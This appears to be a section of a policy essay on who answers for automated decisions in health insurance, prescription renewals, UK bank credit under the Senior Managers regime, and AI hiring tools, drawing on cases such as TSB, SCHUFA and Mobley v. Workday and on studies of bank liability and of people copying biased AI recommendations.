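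California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision, and any tool the insurer uses in the process must use the patient's own medical history, not only group data. This would rule out a denial based only on a comparison with earlier patients. But like the EU AI Act, the law sets no minimum review time per case. It also does little for patients like those in the nH Predict case, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

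### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing prescription renewals that no clinician signs. Drug Topics (2026) reports that the state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions under a 12-month agreement from late 2025. The service began in January 2026 and covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from issuing new prescriptions, changing a treatment plan or handling controlled substances.

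A patient proves their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. If the system finds a warning sign, such as a drug interaction, it refers the case to a human clinician. Otherwise it sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy, for $4. A physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, as Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains.

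That test is useful but small. If the physician finds no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, which would mean about 120 serious errors in the next 10,000 renewals.

The agreement includes malpractice coverage for the AI's decisions, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. An injured patient may therefore be able to collect from an insurer without proving that a particular doctor was careless. The insurer also has a reason to monitor the error rate, since it pays for the errors. After the first 250 renewals, no clinician risks a licence over each renewal.

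In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate shutdown (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They said that automatic renewals bypass clinical safeguards, and they complained that the board had not learned of the agreement until after it was made. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It kept the pilot running but said it could change or cancel the program if the system missed safety benchmarks. The board has only an advisory role, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

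Doctronic's founders argue that the existing system is more dangerous, citing 125,000 deaths a year among people who do not take their medicines as prescribed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing pilot*. Faster renewals could prevent some of these deaths, but people also stop taking medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. A fair test would compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renew through a doctor, and count both missed doses and harmful renewals. Medical Economics (2026) reported that early results looked promising and that the pilot was still running in late May.

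The first licensed person to see an automated renewal may now be the pharmacist who fills it. Pharmacists have their own professional duties and can refuse a prescription that looks wrong. But if they see only the prescription and not the patient's answers to the chatbot, they could be blamed for an error they had little chance of catching.

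## Named senior managers and automated credit decisions

British financial regulation can hold executives personally responsible. If a bank's credit model wrongly refuses thousands of applicants, the head of lending or technology, rather than the loan officer who signed the refusals, will probably have to answer to a regulator. Elish's argument about misplaced blame also supports this approach, because an executive can change the model, the cut-off or the officers' caseload.

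### How the regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has covered banks since March 2016, and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks mainly at how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, looks at whether banks and insurers are safe. The regime has four steps:

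1. The firm divides its activities among its senior managers and sets out each one's duties in a Statement of Responsibilities.
2. The regulator decides whether to approve each manager for the role.
3. The manager must then take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules in their area and to keep it under effective control.
4. If something goes wrong, the regulator compares what the manager did with what it could reasonably expect of someone in that job.

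The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two grounds for action against a senior manager. The first is the manager's duty to prevent breaches by the firm. The regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible at the time for the part of the business involved, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. The second is the conduct rules, which apply to the manager's own behaviour. FCA guidance on these rules emphasises "personal culpability", meaning that the manager acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard.

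An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this requirement in 2016, before the regulators had used it. The change matters for AI because the regulator must now show what a careful manager would have done about a model that nobody fully understands.

A regulator can censure a manager publicly, impose a fine with no fixed upper limit, suspend the manager's approval or ban them from the industry. FCA rules forbid the firm to pay the fine, though insurance can cover legal costs. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence with a maximum sentence of seven years.

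### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The clearest case of personal liability for a technology failure is the Prudential Regulation Authority's fine against the former information head of the British bank TSB, though it involved no AI or credit decisions. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. The data arrived intact, but customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

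Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible under his Statement of Responsibilities for designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent company, which was building the platform. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes his handling of a letter that SABIS sent on 5 April, about two weeks before the move. In it, SABIS said it was confident that the platform was ready and referred to assurances from its own suppliers. But some tests were unfinished, some suppliers had yet to give their assurances, and those that had given them had attached caveats. The PRA found that the assurances were partly statements of "good intention or expectation" rather than of completed work.

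Abarca told colleagues that he was satisfied the bank could rely on the letter. He did not find out whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically, and the letter never reached the board. He had also not made TSB formally reassess SABIS after earlier, smaller launches ran into trouble. The PRA concluded that he had failed to take reasonable steps and fined him £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled.

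Abarca could have taken the modest steps of asking which tests SABIS had finished, reading the caveats and showing the letter to the board. He was not reckless, since the PRA credits him with an important part in postponing the migration from November 2017. As with a negligence claim, though, he would probably have faced no action over the letter if the migration had gone smoothly.

The PRA and FCA had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million, as the Bank of England announced. The personal fine was about one six-hundredth of the bank's and came five years after the migration. This would not greatly frighten an executive who thought only about money, though a public notice naming them could do much more damage to their career.

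Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurances. They did not settle when a senior manager is liable for the failings of subordinates, which are the more likely problem at a lender where hundreds of people and several models make decisions. Regulators had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, though opening an investigation does not establish fault.

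### "On the hook" for AI

British regulators have chosen to apply the senior managers regime to AI instead of writing new rules. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Geale of the FCA told MPs that firms were adopting AI cautiously because "somebody is on the hook through the senior managers regime". He rejected a new senior management role for AI, and said that "I did not understand it" would be no defence. But when an MP asked whether regulators had ever told a firm that its managers were not on top of its AI, he said he knew of no case.

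Geale did mention enforcement over an older kind of automated lending. A high-cost, short-term lender had not properly understood its algorithm, and the results for customers were poor. This suggests that the FCA can deal with a bad credit model, but he did not say that any individual had been penalised. He also said that his supervisors look at a firm's controls, results and customer complaints, not at the code of individual models. Complaints may not reveal every wrongful refusal, because applicants who blame their own credit history may never complain.

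The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, criticised this approach. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the Committee concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need before they use AI, and on their accountability for any harm. The Committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools, and that fear of personal liability might be holding back adoption.

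In March the FCA promised to publish examples of good and poor practice. The Committee published formal replies from the Treasury and the regulators on 16 April, as reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The government was also reforming the regime that spring, building on July 2025 proposals to cut the regime's administrative burden by about half through simpler approvals and fewer routine filings. Those proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps but did not explain how it applies to AI.

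The examples appeared on 19 October as the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026). According to the National Law Review, they describe good senior managers as taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own area, and asking for expert help when they need it. Human oversight should be "meaningful" and not a box-ticking exercise. Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it, so staff had no clear way to report problems or challenge decisions. Others had accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, as Abarca did with SABIS.

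Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that the FCA's publication, which includes 20 short case studies, creates no new requirements. A manager who follows the examples has a better argument if investigated, but no guarantee of protection.

### Five levels of autonomy

The FCA's board had also asked Sheldon Mills, who was about to leave the regulator, to study how AI could change retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, describes five levels of AI autonomy by what each leaves the person to do. The lending examples in this table are illustrations.

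| Level | Person's role | Example at a lender | Mills's view of the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The officer asks an AI system to summarise an applicant's accounts | Works well |
| 2 | Collaborator | The officer and the system assess the file together | Works well |
| 3 | Consultant | The system recommends a refusal and the officer decides | Works well, but people may need to challenge the output |
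| 4 | Approver | The system prepares the refusal and the officer authorises it | Oversight becomes harder |
| 5 | Observer | The system refuses applicants within set limits and the officer monitors the results | Human control becomes hard to prove |

Mills thinks a senior manager remains accountable at every level, but that accountability is harder to exercise at the top of the scale. When an opaque model changes over time and no person makes the individual decisions, a regulator may struggle to identify who was responsible. He thinks clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing models before and after launch would help.

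No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the basic model of accountability. This does not necessarily mean the model works well, because regulated firms know the current rules and could reasonably fear that new ones would be stricter.

Levels 3 and 4 are also hard to tell apart in practice. A loan officer who has a recommendation, a written right to disagree and forty files to finish is formally a "consultant", but if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation, the role is more like an approver's. Mills acknowledges that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded or lack information, so a bank cannot establish its level from the job description alone.

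The person in the table is usually not the senior manager, who rarely sees an individual file at any level. The level does affect what evidence the manager has about the model. At level 3, officers who disagree with the model's output override it and complain, and the record of this can reveal a flaw. At level 5, the manager has to rely on planned tests and monitoring.

Autonomy alone doesn't explain the strain, though. For decades, lenders have used simple scorecards to refuse applicants automatically, which is level 5 by this definition. Mills notes that older credit models mostly behaved predictably once in use. A fixed scorecard that refuses people without review may therefore be easier for a manager to answer for than a changing model that only gives advice. A scale that combined autonomy with predictability would be a better guide to where the regime fails.

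### What "reasonable steps" leaves open

It is often unclear which senior manager would be held responsible for an automated credit decision. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology, and the chief risk officer. But the head of lending is also responsible for credit decisions, and the firm doubts that any of the three could escape responsibility by blaming the others. When responsibilities overlap, each manager may also leave the checking to the others. TSB had two managers responsible for outsourcing, but its records listed Abarca as responsible for the relationship with SABIS, which made it easier to hold him to account.

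The standard of care is harder to settle. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, despite advice that it may occasionally behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95 per cent of cases the result is the same as before, but in the other 5 per cent the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but calls the question arguable under the present rules.

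The example leaves out two facts that ought to matter: how often people made equally serious mistakes under the old process, and how long the tool's failures continued. Approving the tool was probably right if people made such mistakes in 8 per cent of cases, but probably not if they did so in 1 per cent. Duration ought to matter because the duty covers stopping a breach as well as preventing it.

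Suppose the tool handles 2,000 applications a week and fails 100 of those customers. A reviewer who carefully re-examines a random sample of 100 decisions from the first week has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. A manager who waits six months for complaints to accumulate will have let about 2,600 failures through. The wait could easily be called careless, even though the original approval could not.

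A lender can find wrongful refusals by granting loans to a small random share of the people its model would refuse, whereas re-examining files may not reveal them. Some of these borrowers will default at the lender's expense, but those who repay will show where the model was wrong. The FCA could say whether it expects large lenders to run this kind of test.

Addleshaw Goddard says detailed checks may be unrealistic if the supplier keeps the workings of its tool secret, but Geale says ignorance is no excuse. These views are compatible if a manager can satisfy the duty by understanding a tool's results without knowing how it works internally. Geale seemed to allow this when he told MPs that managers should understand what they are deploying or what they are trying to achieve. If the duty requires more than that, the safe course is not to buy tools whose workings are secret.

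The industry disagrees about how much detail it wants. According to Brusnahan's *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*, the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight". TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of its members would welcome non-binding examples, while others fear that examples would harden into rules. Both concerns are reasonable, since careful managers worry when a standard is vague, and firms may be tempted to do only what a precise one lists.

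### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a credit applicant can still ask for human intervention, give their own account and contest the result.

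In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered how this applies to SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked about the data behind the score, SCHUFA supplied the score and a general explanation but kept secret how it weighted the different factors. It argued that it only provided information and that the lender made the decision.

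The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough that it could include calculating the probability that someone will repay. It held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

A narrower reading would have left the applicant with rights against both SCHUFA and the lender but no useful answer from either. SCHUFA could have refused to explain its score because it did not decide on the loan, and the lender could not have explained a score that it did not calculate.

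A loan officer's signature no longer reliably keeps a lender's decision outside Article 22. If the officer follows a low score in nearly every case, the decision has in effect been made by the time the score arrives. The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. Following the score 98 times in 100 probably counts as strong reliance, but 70 times might not. A lender could respond by encouraging officers to override the score occasionally for appearance's sake, which Almog's experiment suggests people will do. A better test would be whether officers had other information and changed the result when it gave them a reason to.

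The ruling does not expose managers personally, because organisations pay the fines under the GDPR. Unlike the threat of a default on an officer's record, it gives refused applicants a way to bring mistakes to light. But as with the patients in the nH Predict case, few may use it, since they may find it easier to try another lender than to argue with the first.

The ruling does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead applies a test of "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. It also lets firms make most significant decisions automatically if people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender therefore has less reason to hire someone just to approve the system's decisions. If it fully automates its refusals, no loan officer can be blamed for them, and the senior manager becomes the obvious person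 to question.

### What liability did to bankers

The best evidence that personal liability changes bankers' behaviour comes from the nineteenth century. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when a banker's household could lose a great deal if the bank failed. Traditionally, a husband's creditors could also take much of the property that his wife brought to the marriage. States passed laws to protect this property, but only for couples who married afterwards. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have different amounts at stake because one had married a few years later.

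Banks whose managers married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to roll over bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression that began in 1873. The differences were largest where the wife was relatively wealthy, as one would expect if the protected property caused them. The researchers found no sign that the extra risk-taking increased investment in the surrounding county.

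Banerjee, Cole and Duflo model penalties that do not grow with the size of the default, which may be why the result on evergreening seems to contradict theirs. The New England bankers lost more when their bank lost more, at least until their money ran out, so hiding a bad loan by lending more was dangerous for them. Fines like Abarca's are closer to the fixed penalties in the model.

Other economists have studied double liability, a rule that applied to the shareholders of many American banks until the 1930s. If a bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and also have to pay up to the face value of their shares.

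| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Esty (1998) | Banks under stricter and looser liability rules in the early twentieth century | Banks under stricter rules held fewer risky assets and were less likely to add risk when they got into trouble |
| Grossman (2001) | State banks under single and double liability | Double liability went with less risk in normal times, but the effect was less apparent during widespread distress |
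| Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) | Two types of bank in New York and New Jersey | Double liability did not reduce risk before the Great Depression, but depositors were less likely to run during it |
| Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) | About 4,200 similar banks in neighbouring states during the Depression | The rate of distress was 29 per cent higher among banks with ordinary limited liability |

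If 20 in every 100 banks with extra liability got into trouble, a rate 29 per cent higher would mean about 26 in every 100 banks without it. The difference is substantial, but the studies disagree about when the rule worked and why. Anderson and colleagues suggest that double liability makes shareholders want less risk because they have more to lose, but also makes depositors feel safer and watch the bank less closely. A senior managers regime might also have opposing effects if boards or regulators become less vigilant because a named executive is responsible.

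This evidence transfers poorly to automated scoring. The New England managers knew their bank's large loans and could refuse them one by one, whereas an executive approves a model that makes thousands of small decisions. Shareholders under double liability lost money automatically when the bank failed, but a regulator must choose to pursue a senior manager and then prove a failure. Most importantly, these studies measure whether banks stayed solvent, so they don't capture the harm to good applicants when a lender becomes safer for depositors by refusing more of them.

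Evidence on the modern regime is much thinner. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of surveyed firms said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour, but they were giving this opinion to the regulator that supervises them. Banks joined the regime in 2016 and most other lenders more than three years later. Comparing similar lenders that joined at different times would be more informative, because it could show whether complaints, defaults or wrongful refusals changed.

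### A reason to refuse, or a reason to write more

Mills offers a strong argument for keeping a named person personally accountable. In a race to adopt AI, a firm might treat regulatory fines as a cost of growth and pass them on to its shareholders. An executive cannot dismiss the end of their own career as easily. Personal accountability also gives the executive an acceptable reason to resist pressure from colleagues, because "I would have to sign for this" is easier to say in a meeting than "I don't trust your model".

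Another difference is that a loan officer gives up their own time to check a decision, while an executive can spend the bank's money. Suppose a credit model has a 2 per cent chance of a failure that would do £5 million of harm, and a £200,000 test would prevent it. The test is worth only £100,000 to society. If a failure would give the head of lending a 50 per cent chance of losing a career worth £1 million, the test is worth £10,000 to her, so she will still order it if the bank pays.

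This helps explain why personal exposure can produce too much paperwork at the top of a firm and too little checking at the bottom. But she would skip the test if it would delay the launch and cost her a £15,000 bonus, even if the possible harm were £20 million and the test were worth £400,000 to society. The way a bank pays its executives can therefore undo much of the regime's intended effect.

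Caution can also harm borrowers. Jessica Rusu of the FCA told the Treasury Committee that new sources of data could help people lenders have traditionally excluded. The customer with the short credit history in the opening example might benefit. If the head of lending keeps the old model because it is safer for their own job, the lender will keep refusing that customer. This would rarely lead to an investigation, since the old model breaks no new rule and the harm is familiar.

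It is hard to tell how much the regime slows adoption. Geale attributes firms' caution to personal accountability, and a Bank of England official told the same hearing that roughly 70 per cent of AI uses were of low importance to the firm. But firms might begin with minor uses anyway because the technology is new and mistakes are embarrassing. Mills cites a 2026 international survey in which 81 per cent of financial firms were adopting AI to some degree and 40 per cent had reached an advanced stage. The threat of personal liability has not stopped the industry from adopting AI, though the survey cannot show what British lenders would have done without that threat.

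The FCA could reduce wasteful caution by publishing worked examples in which a tool fails and the manager is not at fault. It could start with Addleshaw Goddard's manager. The FCA might say that she is not at fault if she measured the old process first, tested the supplier's claims, checked a random sample every week and had the power to switch the tool off. A manager who knew this would spend the bank's money on those four things instead of on more documentation. The FCA should also publish an example in which the manager is at fault for keeping a bad old model too long, so that refusing to deploy a better one is not automatically the safest choice.

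## Hiring, where harm shows only in aggregate

Like a loan officer who refuses a good borrower, a recruiter who rejects a good applicant is unlikely to find out, because the applicant goes to work somewhere else. Employers also reject most applicants, including many who could do the job, so someone rereading a rejected CV could rarely say that the decision was wrong. If hiring software discriminates, people can see it only by comparing its results for hundreds of applicants.

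### The four-fifths comparison

Since 1978, American federal agencies have used a rule of thumb for such comparisons. They divide each group's pass rate by the rate of the group that does best, and generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of a harmful difference. Suppose an employer's software screens 400 applicants:

| Group | Applied | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
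| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Women | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. If the software gave men and women the same chance, a gap at least this large would appear only about 2 per cent of the time.

No single recruiter's decisions reveal that the software passes 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. If 20 recruiters each handle ten men and ten women, the average recruiter passes three men and two women. About 60 per cent of recruiters who follow this software will pass more men than women, but so will about 40 per cent of those who follow software that passes 25 per cent of both.

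A rejected woman cannot prove much from her own case either. The software rejected 160 women, and at the men's pass rate it would have rejected 140. If the gap is the software's fault, 20 of the 160, or one in eight, would otherwise have passed. She therefore cannot show that she would more likely than not have passed, just as the patient whom correct treatment would probably not have saved cannot show that it would have saved him.

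A manager sees a bad hire at work every day and may remember which recruiter recommended that person. Recruiters therefore have the same one-sided incentive as loan officers who answer only for defaults.

The ratio can also be unreliable in small samples. If 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women pass, it is still 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than half the time. Even a large and reliable gap is not enough to determine whether the employer broke the law.

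### Who can be sued

Applicants bring discrimination claims first against the employer. They can allege intentional discrimination or "disparate impact", meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. An employer can usually defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

Recruiters face little legal risk. Federal appeals courts have mostly held that individual employees are not personally liable under the main federal laws against employment discrimination. Some state and city laws do allow claims against individuals, and an older federal statute allows them for intentional race discrimination. But a recruiter who approves a biased shortlist without knowing about the bias would be hard to hold liable under a law that requires intent.

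Even employers may face few claims. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, experts think AI hiring tools have led to few lawsuits partly because applicants do not know employers use them. A 2025 executive order by President Trump also turned federal enforcement away from disparate impact, though private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims.

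### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known lawsuit over AI in hiring is against Workday, which supplies recruitment software to employers. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and all of them rejected him. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, one rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. The timing suggests that the rejection was automated but does not show that it was discriminatory.

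Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023. He argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent because its software helped decide whom to recommend or reject. Workday replied that it only supplied software and made no hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the agent theory proceed. She held that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer for the purposes of the case, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

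On 16 May 2025 the judge provisionally approved a nationwide "collective" for the age claims against Workday. Under the federal age discrimination law, a court can notify people who may have the same claim, and they can then choose to join. More than 15,000 people joined. Members must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

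On 22 June 2026, the judge rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to narrow the case, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She let applicants from other states bring claims under California's employment discrimination law. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the software from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. She also let stand a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment, which may disadvantage people with disabilities or illnesses.

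In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Duane Morris describes their central argument as being that Workday used the same screening technology across its customers, so a court can decide once, for everyone, whether it discriminates. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny, it made these arguments:

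- Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- Employers' own recruiters and managers choose whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only job by job.
- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that an AI feature assessed them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from Workday contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
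- Plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has not decided whether the software discriminates.

The argument about individual jobs has some merit. Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply for one job, and half of each group passes, while 100 men and 150 women apply for another, and a tenth of each group passes. In total, 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women pass, as in the earlier table, even though women and men pass at the same rate for each job. The plaintiffs need statistics that compare people who applied for similar jobs.

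The comparison between the 112 employers and the other 500 is less persuasive. Rejection and silence are common responses to job applications everywhere, so a biased feature could lower older applicants' pass rate from 20 to 15 per cent without changing what most of them experienced. A better test would compare pass rates by age at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on. Neither the plaintiffs nor Workday can measure the effect without some record of applicants' ages.

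Workday wants the court to break up the collective and leave its members free to bring their own cases, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Each member would then have to pay for statistical experts to support a claim over a few possible interviews. Few people could afford this, so a vendor would face much less risk even if its software had harmed many applicants.

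### What people do with biased recommendations

Employers often describe human review as a safeguard against biased software. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this with 528 Americans recruited online. Participants chose three of five applicants to interview for one of 16 jobs. Two applicants were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs. The fifth was unqualified and was included partly to disguise the experiment's purpose.

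Participants had four minutes for each set of CVs, or about a minute for each qualified applicant. They did one round without AI, then three rounds in random order with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either matched or reversed preferences the researchers had measured in real language models. The researchers excluded rounds with errors or unqualified choices, which left 1,526 rounds.

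Anyone who chose three of the four qualified applicants had to favour one racial group by two to one. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured the white applicants. The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

| Recommendation | AI, high-paid jobs | Participants, high-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
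| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Always favours white applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Always favours the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it about 90 per cent of the time for high-paid jobs.

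If people favour the white applicants in 75 per cent of shortlists, 87.5 per cent of the white applicants and 62.5 per cent of the others get an interview. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, whereas without AI it was about 0.99. Yet every shortlist in the calculation includes at least one applicant from each group, so none looks suspicious on its own.

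Scepticism about the AI gave only partial protection. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, a severe bias that matched common stereotypes changed choices by about 4 percentage points, while the same bias in the opposite direction changed them by about 49 points. They may have recognised and discounted the stereotypical bias but missed the opposite one because they did not expect it. An earlier experiment with German and Turkish applicants, which Kyra Wilson and colleagues cite, found that people relied less on biased recommendations when they noticed the bias.

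Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Their choices were then about 13 percentage points less stereotypical. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) presents this as a 13 per cent drop in bias, but the underlying paper reports only a trend, in which none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result also averages rounds with and without biased advice, so it does not show that the test helped people resist the AI in particular.

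In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring task, telling participants that they were responsible did not make them check significantly more. However, each participant saw each level of bias only once, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern. They also had nothing to lose, so the experiment cannot show how recruiters would behave if they risked dismissal. The participants were not professional recruiters, though their hiring experience did not seem to affect their choices.

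People in the experiment copied the tool's bias in whichever direction it ran, so an employer that replaces a biased tool with a neutral one can expect its recruiters' choices to change as well. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, told the University of Washington that she did not want to place all the responsibility on the people using AI.

### State and city rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the rule best suited to aggregate harm. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has compared the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The employer in the first example would have to publish its ratio of 0.67, but the law does not require the ratio to reach 0.8.

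Compliance seems poor. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, looked for audits from 391 employers and found only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit, according to Jordan Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

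Regulations in force in California since October 2025 confirm that the state's existing discrimination law covers automated decision systems in hiring. They also require employers to keep the related records for four years, which preserves evidence that applicants could use to make an aggregate comparison. Whether an employer tested for bias can matter when someone sues, so employers have a reason to test.

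A second California law, SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), covers only discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other evidence, such as the employee's work or witness interviews. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define "primarily".

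The employer must also tell the dismissed employee that a person corroborated the decision and name a contact who can answer questions. The penalty for a violation is $500. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the system.

Human review makes more sense for dismissals than for hiring. A reviewer can compare a low productivity score with the employee's actual work, and the employee knows about the decision and can challenge it. But a reviewer who looks at dismissals one at a time could still miss that a system dismisses too many older workers. In October 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that would have covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that he objected to its notification requirements for "even the most innocuous tools".

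Colorado passed a more ambitious AI Act in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. National Law Review still lists Colorado among the places that restrict automated employment decisions.

None of these rules makes a named executive or recruiter personally answerable:

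| Rule | Decisions covered | Who bears the duty | What an individual does |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | The employer or employment agency | An independent auditor calculates the ratios |
| California, 2025 regulations | Employment decisions generally | The employer, and in some cases its agents | No specific role |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | The employer | A reviewer corroborates the result, and a contact answers questions |
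| Colorado, AI Act as passed in 2024 | Hiring and other important decisions | Developers and deployers | No specific role |

A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 also leaves responsibility with the employer. Jordan Mills reports that it bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

### Exposing the person who chooses the tool

The person who chooses and monitors the software, perhaps a head of recruitment, can see a gap between men's and women's pass rates that individual recruiters cannot. Suppose the software screens 40,000 applications a year, half of them from women, and passes men and women at the rates in the first table. Each year, 2,000 fewer women pass than would at the men's rate. After a month, the gap would be much too large to be due to chance, and an analyst could find it in an afternoon. The head of recruitment could then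 change the settings, demand an explanation from the vendor or stop using the software.

The same argument supports naming a senior manager for a bank's credit model. The University of Washington experiment strengthens it by showing that people pass on a tool's bias, but it does not show that an executive with more to lose would buy a better tool.

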